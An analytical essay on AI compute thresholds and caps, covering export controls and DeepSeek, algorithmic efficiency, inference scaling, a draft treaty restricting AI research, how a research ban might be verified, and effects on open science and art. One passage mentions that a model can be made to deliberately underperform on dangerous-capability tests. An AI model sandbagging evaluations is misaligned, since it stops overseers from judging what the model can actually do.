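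Several accounts attribute this work to scarce compute. A Brookings commentary argues that DeepSeek's engineers turned to efficient training because they could not get unlimited computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes compute-efficient models and software optimization as Chinese developers' adjustment to the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But chip companies' patents are weak evidence of whether AI developers found better algorithms.

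The opposing case is that efficiency would have improved anyway. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that American companies also constantly try to get more from a fixed compute budget, which has produced smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scarcity also limits experiments. RAND argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips should be ahead of the large laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because start-ups usually also have less money and fewer experienced researchers.

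Peter Barnett's catalog gives some reason to doubt that scarcity reduced the compute DeepSeek needed for research. It includes five 2024 innovations that DeepSeek developed and used in V3. Four of them took between 8.6 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while the three innovations from other teams that year took between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³. DeepSeek made its finished model efficient, but it used about as much compute as its competitors to develop the methods. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked all five DeepSeek innovations.

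The other 12 innovations in V3 came from outside DeepSeek. They include an American method for training with 8-bit numbers and a technique for predicting several tokens at once, from a team in the United States and France. DeepSeek combined and extended work by researchers the export controls did not affect, but a worldwide cap would have reduced those researchers' compute too.

It is also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success to factors including strategic hardware purchases, in-house expertise and many small improvements. It finds that the company used gaps and delays in the controls to obtain advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly credits the company with genuine breakthroughs but also blames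 flaws in how the United States first applied the controls.

The government tightened the rules further in December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). V3 appeared the same month, so it isn't evidence of how Chinese researchers respond to those restrictions. Chinese companies could also still rent advanced chips abroad.

DeepSeek shows that a capable company can make large efficiency gains when its access to chips is partly restricted. Nobody knows whether it would have made fewer gains with more chips. Its experience is also weak evidence about the effects of a cap too tight to allow experiments as large as the ones it ran.

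### Who is short of compute?

A survey from before these events suggests that a compute cap would affect a minority of AI researchers much more than the rest. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 researchers in the United States, conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Ninety percent rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data.

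If their budget doubled, about half of respondents would first hire more people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. They also reported abandoning projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute, though 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason.

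The researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough in the future. They may have chosen topics that require large experiments, in which case a cap would affect their work most. CSET similarly concludes that restricting compute may hold back some types of AI research more than others.

The survey is a poor guide to today's leading AI companies. Two-thirds of respondents worked at universities, and the survey took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The sample also included too few heavy users of compute to support strong conclusions about them.

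Those heavy users matter disproportionately to the effect of a compute limit. Industry researchers produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog, including most of those that took the largest experiments. But academics produced the other seven, and six of these, including FlashAttention, took less compute than GPT-2. A cap that stopped the largest experiments would still let many researchers look for such low-compute improvements.

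## Who gains when the same capability needs less compute?

A better algorithm lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, and lets the large ones go further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Such an improvement weakens a compute limit meant to keep everyone below a fixed capability, but a limit meant to keep one developer ahead of another can still work.

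### Two effects of one improvement

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h gives the compute it buys, and f_a gives the performance p that current algorithms get from that compute. Both conversions improve over time. The access effect is the fall in the spending needed for a given performance, and the performance effect is the rise in performance for a given level of spending.

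Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Over roughly that period, chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months. Together those rates imply a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall. Only the algorithmic part, about 40-fold, would have weakened a limit counted in FLOP. Cheaper chips instead increase the number of developers who can afford to train up to the limit.

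Suppose a large developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one with 10²⁴. At 2024 rental prices, their final training runs would cost roughly $70 million and $700,000. Capability X takes 10²⁵ FLOP, so only the large developer can reach it. Then both developers adopt algorithms that are ten times as efficient.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, before and after | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
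| Effective compute after the improvement | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Can it reach X before? | No | Yes |
| Can it reach X after? | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction error before | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| Prediction error after | 1.91 | 1.86 |

The small developer can now reach X, and the large one can train a model that nobody could have trained before. The large developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute, but its lead in prediction error has shrunk by about a third. These error figures are only illustrative, because they extrapolate the corrected scaling formula given earlier well beyond the runs it was fitted to. Pilz and colleagues argue more generally that if additional compute brings rapidly diminishing returns, a leader's advantage shrinks even if its share of compute doesn't fall.

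Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute can gain almost nothing there, and others catch up. But in competitive settings such as financial trading, a very small advantage can be worth a great deal.

The example holds spending constant, but large developers have also increased their spending, which widens the leader's advantage. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Large developers can widen the advantage further by keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and training methods but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4.

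### Staying ahead or preventing a capability

Compute limits can keep working as algorithms improve if the aim is to stay ahead. If export controls hold a rival to a hundredth of the leader's compute, an algorithmic improvement that both sides adopt makes both sides' models better but leaves the compute ratio unchanged. This works only if the leader keeps finding uses for its additional compute and the rival cannot copy or download the leader's models.

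The risk from cyberattacks depends partly on how far the defender's model is ahead of the attacker's. A company with a stronger model can find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models find them, and it can also run more copies of its model. This lead helps only if somebody uses it, and Pilz and colleagues note that large developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them. Automated defenses might also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which would create other risks.

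A compute limit has less lasting value when its aim is to prevent a fixed capability. Suppose X is the ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A large company's much better model then offers little protection, because even if it is better at biology, it may not find a cure in time. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP keeps X out of reach today, but anyone training at the cap can reach it after a tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about two years if efficiency triples every year.

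Some biological tools may never come near a compute limit. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which sixteen H100s could perform in under two hours by the earlier arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in designing a weapon. Sastry and colleagues also list specialized low-compute models among the limits of compute governance.

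A compute limit mainly delays a fixed danger. Governments could use the delay to require DNA synthesis laboratories to screen their orders, for example, so that knowledge alone would not be enough to make a pathogen. A reporting threshold can also help, even though it prevents nothing. Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the largest models, so governments can learn from large developers' reports what smaller developers will be able to do later.

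A worldwide cap on training compute involves a tradeoff that export controls do not. It delays the dangerous capability for everyone, but it also removes the compute lead a defender could have used. When the capability becomes possible under the cap, no one will have trained a much larger model to defend against it, although models from before the cap might still help.

### How long followers take

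If two developers use equally good algorithms, the time the smaller one takes to reach the larger one's present level depends on the gap in their compute and the yearly gain in efficiency:

delay = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly gain)

With the example's hundredfold gap, the delay is 4.2 years if algorithmic progress is threefold a year and about 20 months if it is sixteenfold. With a tenfold gap, each delay is half as long. If chips also deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a small developer with a fixed budget closes the hundredfold gap in a little over three years at threefold progress, instead of 4.2.

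In an early case that moved faster, the company Mosaic claimed two years after GPT-3 that it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price. The claim is plausible, since the formula gives about 19 months for a tenfold gap in spending if algorithms improve threefold a year and chips improve at the same rate as before. Alibaba's newer model, described earlier, closed a tenfold gap in compute in under eight months.

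The lag of open-weight models is the time between a closed model's release and the release of a comparable model that anyone can download. It depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on how quickly they can train. A company with a huge training budget can end the wait in a day by publishing its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Distillation can also shorten the lag. A short lag therefore doesn't show that small developers could have trained the model themselves.

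An average lag also doesn't apply equally to every danger, since a follower can be close to the leader overall and still trail in one skill, as GPT-5-mini does in recalling facts. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how long followers take to match the leaders at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That could take more or less time than matching them on general tests.

### Using more compute to answer

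Developers can also improve results by using more compute after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model writes a working program on one attempt in ten, and a test can identify the working programs. If the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The user pays for 22 times as much inference, while the model and its training compute are unchanged.

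Using more inference compute works best where answers are easy to check, as in some mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

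Using more inference compute in place of training offers a way around a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference. At the exchange rate Ord cites, replacing that much training would take between 100 and about 16,000 times the usual inference compute, and the gains may level off before the upper end of that range.

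Current thresholds miss this because they count operations only up to the end of training. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

The compute needed for inference affects ordinary businesses and malicious users very differently. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ if it reasons for a hundred times as long. A company answering a billion questions a day with the longer reasoning would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP daily, twice the EU's threshold for an entire training run. A malicious user who needed only a thousand such answers would use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, a millionth of the company's daily use.

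Ord draws several conclusions from this difference. If the best performance takes a hundred times as much inference, a company's chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks when a new model is ready. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people, which would give governments some time to study them before they spread. Stealing a model or downloading an open-weight one would also be less attractive, since the user would still have to pay for the inference. But a person who wants help with one weapon needs few answers, so heavy inference could let that person get dangerous help from more models.

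Ord's first version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, said this shift would make open-weight models less important. The later report adds "somewhat," which better fits the exception for small-scale misuse.

Inference is also harder to monitor than training because it doesn't need one enormous data center. Even a limit on the number of chips would do little to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

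Developers also use inference during training. They have a model work through problems at length, then train a new model on the results. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model partly on the outputs of o1, its first reasoning model. A company could repeat this process to speed up progress while keeping its strongest systems to itself, and governments would then know less about what those systems can do. The EU's threshold covers some of this compute because it counts what is used to generate synthetic training data, but a threshold that counted only pre-training would miss it.

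### Is training compute a good sign of danger?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the language model company Cohere. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be useful. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the argument to policymakers.

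Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the formula C = 6ND, while Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters, took only 5 × 10²³. A compute threshold would rank the smaller model higher, as Hooker's argument suggests it should.

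Her other objections don't depend on model size. Two models can use the same compute even though only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Scaling laws predict a model's error, not when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. She also points out that none of the policies explains why its threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

The American order's lower threshold for biological models illustrates the problem. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold of 10²³ operations by a factor of six but did not appear much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust automatically and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

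Lennart Heim, a co-author of the efficiency paper, and Leonie Koessler replied to her in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, each imperfectly. But they defend using compute as an initial filter, with decisions about safeguards based on later tests.

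A filter has to be cheap and available early. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more informative, but they are expensive and require a trained model, and a developer can make the model deliberately underperform. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which face additional duties once they have 45 million monthly users.

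This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. Under EU law, a developer above the threshold can show that its model poses no systemic risk. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because later tests can't correct a mistake about a model that nobody tests. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model on other grounds, including its number of users and the quality of its data, but officials would first have to notice the model.

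Compute thresholds now seem likely to cover many models, contrary to Hooker's worry that they would apply to almost none. By July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model above the EU's threshold, although outside estimates suggested a few more. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If that is roughly right, regulators may have more models than they can examine.

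Her warning about methods outside pre-training has held up better. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. A year later, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, as for its pre-training, so counting only pre-training would miss about half of the total. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning alone took about 10²⁶ FLOP.

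Heim and Koessler also expected that post-training would not let models skip several generations of growth in compute. They cited estimates that post-training was worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Ho's review attributes a roughly tenfold gain on some tests to the first reasoning models, which is within that range. A regulator could allow for a gain of that size by setting the threshold ten times lower, as Heim and Koessler suggested, but larger gains from inference would require a larger margin.

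By September 2026, according to Ansari, a position combining parts of both arguments was emerging in the research. It holds that training thresholds are useful for a first screening, but that regulators also need rules for inference. Such rules would raise problems that training thresholds mostly avoid. Monitoring individual questions intrudes much more on users' privacy than counting the operations in a training run. Of the twenty methods Ansari examined for governing inference, fifteen use technology that companies already operate, but he rated none of them adequate against a capable state running its own models.

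## What would keep a compute limit effective, and what would that cost open research?

A government can respond to falling compute requirements by lowering the limit, having regulators revise it using capability tests, restricting the research that makes training more efficient, or accepting that the limit will work only temporarily. Only restricting research addresses the reason compute requirements fall, but it would also do the most damage to open science.

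### Lowering the limit

Dividing the limit by the gain in algorithmic efficiency keeps it as strict as it was at first, but brings ever smaller users under it. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored also shrinks threefold a year. The draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s would fall to a single chip after two and a half years, or after about six years at the slowest published rate of improvement, 1.6-fold a year. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would need monitoring, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments could instead monitor a large amount of compute from the start, but smaller users would then be monitored sooner.

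A lower limit also covers more models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written, and each additional model means more work for its developer and the regulator. Adding a cost test can protect small companies and universities. California's vetoed SB 1047, as amended, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that compute cost more than $100 million.

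The cost test works against the purpose of lowering the limit. At the 2024 rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, below the test's $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. Because $100 million buys more compute every year, the test raises the effective limit, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The article also suggests a lower threshold for open-source models, at least for some duties, because anyone can train them further and nobody can withdraw them. A university that published its model could then face duties that a company with an equally capable private model would avoid.

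### Revising the limit and testing models

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10²⁵ FLOP.

It isn't obvious that the Commission should lower its threshold. The Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the level it targets rises as the frontier advances. In a study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. If 81 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, as in the projection cited earlier, the Commission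 would have to raise its threshold more than tenfold to cover only twenty. Better algorithms don't weaken this kind of threshold, but a model with a dangerous capability drops out of its scope once enough others have overtaken it. A government worried about amateurs making pathogens would need to lower the threshold instead.

Revision also has to be fast. The US Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold before taking public comments. The draft treaty goes further and allows the head of its technical body to immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's governing council, both approved it. Researchers could therefore find their work restricted before they had a chance to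 object.

A law could index its compute limit to algorithmic progress so that the limit adjusts automatically, much as some payments are adjusted for inflation. For example, it could set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute at 2023 efficiency. But there is no agreed way to calculate the index, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ too widely to be the basis for one.

Capability tests avoid this problem because they examine the model itself. They include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports such tests as a complement to thresholds but lists several weaknesses. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, no standard method exists, and testers can show that a model has a capability much more easily than that it lacks one.

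Capability tests suit a reporting threshold better than a cap, because a test can find a dangerous model only after someone has trained it, and a cap is meant to prevent that training. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

### What the treaty would restrict

The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The restriction on training methods would cover selecting and generating data, but not writing better prompts for a finished model. The treaty includes more efficient chips because a data center that draws less power is easier to hide, but restricting them would also mean giving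 up savings in electricity.

An international office would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and stop prohibited research. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research themselves. The office could change these categories and extend them to approaches other than machine learning that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

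Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here, partly because steady algorithmic progress would gradually make the compute limits useless. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods.

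### "The Closing Window"

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, who compiled the catalog of 36 innovations, argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. A training limit works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless, and algorithmic progress undermines both conditions.

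How soon this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. At the fastest published rate, a tenfold gain takes about seven months, which fits Barnett's claim, but at the slowest it takes nearly five years. A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, although Barnett's own catalog suggests that the treaty's cap alone would still allow most of this research. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to a halt of decades, which the treaty is designed to allow, than to a pause of a year or two.

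He also rates fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and heavier use of inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate autonomously |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
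| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Governments can search for hidden chips or reopen talks about inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a method. Models are almost as hard to withdraw. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Even if a developer deleted every copy of a dangerous model, no known technique would let it prove this to another country.

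Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly enough to include a model that somebody could modify to help build a harmful one. An open-weight model could therefore qualify long before it could do serious harm itself, and a government that adopted this definition might restrict open releases quite early. Barnett wants governments to act early because he accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. However, none of his recommendations for today restricts research. He asks governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow what AI systems can do, and pursue diplomacy.

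### Could anyone verify a research ban?

Research is harder to inspect than a data center. Barnett suggests that governments track the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI and interview them regularly. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states might refuse to open their classified programs to foreign inspectors. That refusal would leave rivals unsure whether a secret AI program existed, even if none did. Tracking people would also achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

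*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 possible measures. But many innovations need only a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best way to find them, and he cites an American financial regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

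Organizations known to do related work would face closer supervision. AI systems could check their code for forbidden methods, full-time auditors could work on site, and monitoring software could run on employees' computers. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. Scher acknowledges that the common practice in computer science of sharing code publicly would have to change for high-risk work.

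Inspectors could also review large training runs for undeclared methods. Someone who discovered a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster could not use it in a monitored data center. These reviews would be useful even if some people evaded the research ban, but they would not affect training in secret facilities.

Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse these measures for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. He doesn't settle which research to restrict, though auditors and automated code reviewers would need a definition to do their work. His paper, Barnett's and the treaty all come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the most detailed plans for such restrictions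 share many assumptions about the danger.

### What open research contributes

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, as Besiroglu and colleagues did in the Chinchilla scaling formula. Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on published results, so a ban on publication would make it harder for independent researchers to tell how quickly a compute limit was weakening. An official body could collect these results in confidence, but outsiders would have little way to check them.

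Open research also supports competition, because developers such as DeepSeek can build on methods that others have published. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61-fold between developers because of their own technologies, while shared progress over the period studied reduced it only 7.5-fold. A publication ban would leave each developer to rely on its own discoveries, making it harder for those behind to catch up.

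The same finding weakens the case for such a ban. If much of the gain comes from unpublished research, controlling publication would not affect it, and governments would have to supervise research inside the companies. Supporters of the treaty would accept that conclusion, since they want to stop the leaders as well as their followers.

Many of the trial runs in DataComp-LM (DCLM), the open contest in filtering training data described earlier, fall below 10²² FLOP, where the treaty requires no approval for training. The contest's 7-billion-parameter model took roughly 10²³ FLOP, so that run would have needed the consent of American and Chinese inspectors. But the treaty could restrict the contest's research however little compute a trial used, because it treats data selection as a training method and the contest's purpose is to find text that makes general-purpose models more capable for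 the same compute.

If the international office classified the contest as prohibited, no university could host it, no foundation could fund it, and no professor could supervise a student's entry. Nobody could publish an improved dataset, though copies of the existing one would still circulate. If the office classified the contest as controlled, it could continue under monitoring. Under Scher's proposed measures, high-risk entrants might have to register their plans and wait for permission to publish, which would be hard to reconcile with a contest open to anyone.

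The restrictions would also affect safety research that depends on this work. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used text from DCLM in its experiments on filtering out dangerous material. By the formula C = 6ND, training one of its models takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the treaty's threshold for inspections. The researchers would have had to show inspectors their code and data, and the treaty's list of approved techniques would have had to include their new filtering method. Officials can make exceptions for activities they consider safe, including safety evaluations, but they would have had to judge this project safe, and either the United States or China could have vetoed the exception.

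### Can general research be separated from narrow research?

Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions can be narrow. The treaty permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots built for particular tasks. They expect negligible damage outside AI, though they concede that restrictions within AI may have to be somewhat broad.

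Some research is easy to classify. A hospital that trains a well-known kind of model to read X-rays is working on a narrow application, and a company that looks for a cheaper way to train chatbots is advancing general-purpose AI. But methods often move between these categories. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer mainly as a better system for translation. FlashAttention speeds up Transformers whether they process medical records or ordinary conversation. Data filtering is just as hard to classify, because a program that removes dangerous biology and one that selects educational pages may differ only in the examples they learned from.

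The voluntary guidelines that biologists agreed on at the 1975 Asilomar conference had clearer boundaries than the treaty. They ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and the biologists could say which organisms they meant. The treaty's test is whether research would "significantly increase model capabilities" or dramatically reduce the compute needed, and researchers often can't know that until they have done the work. Scher himself says that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. American law on nuclear secrets is a precedent for much broader control, but it is unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to classify private research in this way.

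Officials could more easily regulate how developers use a method. A government could allow only approved techniques in large training runs, as the treaty's list would, but leave research and publication unrestricted. The DCLM organizers could then continue their contest at small scale and publish their findings. But anyone with a hidden cluster could also use the published methods, so this rule would protect a compute limit less well than the full treaty. How much less depends mainly on the number and size of those clusters.

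### Accepting that the limit buys time

A government could also leave research unrestricted and treat the compute limit as temporary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a period when only a few developers have a new capability is useful, because others can use that time to develop safety practices and defenses before the capability spreads.

The length of that period depends on the returns to additional compute as well as the yearly gain in efficiency. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose budget keeps growing with one that always spends $1,000 on training. Because additional compute brings diminishing returns, the larger developer eventually keeps only a narrow lead. With an older scaling law, this turning point comes about ten years after the small budget was enough to build a leading model, and with newer laws it comes sooner.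 These estimates depend on both developers having the same algorithms, so large companies that keep their methods secret could stay ahead for longer.

Buying time works best when governments know what they need to do with it. Requiring DNA laboratories to screen their orders is a defined task that governments could finish in a few years, but making superintelligence safe is not. Scher and colleagues argue that even a five-year pause might be too short, although it could reduce the risk substantially. They want a halt that can last for decades, and a compute limit that weakens every year can't provide one unless governments also slow algorithmic research.

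## Would limits on compute restrict art and culture?

Writers, musicians and filmmakers use AI models, and a limit on compute could deny them tools they would otherwise have had. How much they would lose depends on how strict the limit is and on whether it applies to training models, running them or owning chips. Even the draft treaty's cap on training would permit models the size of the first popular image generators, though only with inspectors' approval. It would ban new video generators and general-purpose models as large as the leading ones of 2024.

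### The argument from cultural production

John Villasenor (2023), in *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, imagines a government that prohibits training or using AI models above a certain size. Villasenor, a professor of law and electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the essay for Scientific American. The argument he describes has four steps:

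1. Generative AI is a medium of expression, which people use to make prose, images, music and video.
2. Making these works takes compute.
3. A cap on compute therefore limits what people can express.
4. Because such works are a key use of generative AI, this limit on expression is one of the cap's main effects and not an incidental one.

He presents this as an argument artists could make, and also gives the reply that a cap would regulate computation whatever its purpose, and that people use large models for many things besides expression. Any loss to artists would be incidental, and the benefit of preventing premature development of very large models would outweigh it. Whether the US Constitution protects artists here is a separate question, since a cap could harm culture and still be lawful.

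Villasenor supports the first step by pointing to disputes over who should own AI-generated images and text, which suggest that people value these works as expression. He also mentions copyright lawsuits, but those are weaker evidence because they concern the human works in the training data. An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine about technology and social justice, argues that real creativity requires intention, which AI lacks. The first step doesn't depend on AI having intentions, since photographers express themselves with cameras, which have none.

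The second step needs more care. All these works take some compute, but a cap affects only those that take more than it allows.

### "Unsupervised"

Villasenor's example is *Unsupervised*, a work by the artist Refik Anadol that filled a 24-by-24-foot screen in the lobby of New York's Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) with constantly changing AI-generated images. The exhibition ran from November 2022 to October 2023, according to MoMA's page *Refik Anadol*.

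Refik Anadol Studio trained the model on 138,151 images from the museum's collection, though the news site ActuIA reports 380,000 images of 138,151 works. The studio used StyleGAN2, an Nvidia system with two networks. One network produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The finished model has an image for every point in a mathematical space, so moving gradually between points turns one picture smoothly into another. The studio wrote its own software to explore that space. According to NAB Amplify, the images at the museum also changed in real time in response to visitors' movements, tracked by a ceiling camera, and data from a weather station in a nearby building.

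The MoMA installation needed little hardware. NVIDIA's *MoMA Installation Marks Breakthrough for AI Art* lists one DGX server with A100 chips for training and another machine with an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. Gizmodo also mentions a desktop-sized machine, the DGX Station A100.

These details give a rough upper bound on the compute. ActuIA reports that the team fed images to its software for six months. A DGX server of this type has eight A100s, each of which can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at full speed throughout, the eight chips would have performed about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the draft treaty's cap. The true figure was probably much lower, since Epoch AI estimates 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for StyleGAN3-R, a later version of the same system.

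*Unsupervised* shows that computation can be art, but none of the three limits considered here would have stopped it. At most, the draft treaty would have required the studio to get inspectors' consent if training took more than 10²² FLOP.

### Creative models against three limits

The table compares other creative models with the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's threshold of 10²⁶. The models' compute figures are estimates from Epoch AI's database and its later lists. Only the treaty would ban models above its cap. The other two columns show what would happen if governments turned those thresholds into caps.

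| Model | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseNet (2019) | Music | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No |
| StyleGAN3-R (2021) | Images | 2.4 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Images | 5.0 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Images | 3.4 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| Movie Gen Video (2024) | Video | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
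| Veo 3 (2025) | Video | No figure | Very likely | Probably | Unknown |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Text, images, audio | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | Text | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Specialized image generators are well below the two higher limits. In a search up to mid-2025, Epoch AI found no image or audio model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It noted that Recraft V3 ranked near the top of image leaderboards although its developer probably lacked the resources for a training run that large. MuseNet is an old model, so newer music generators may take far more compute than its figure in the table.

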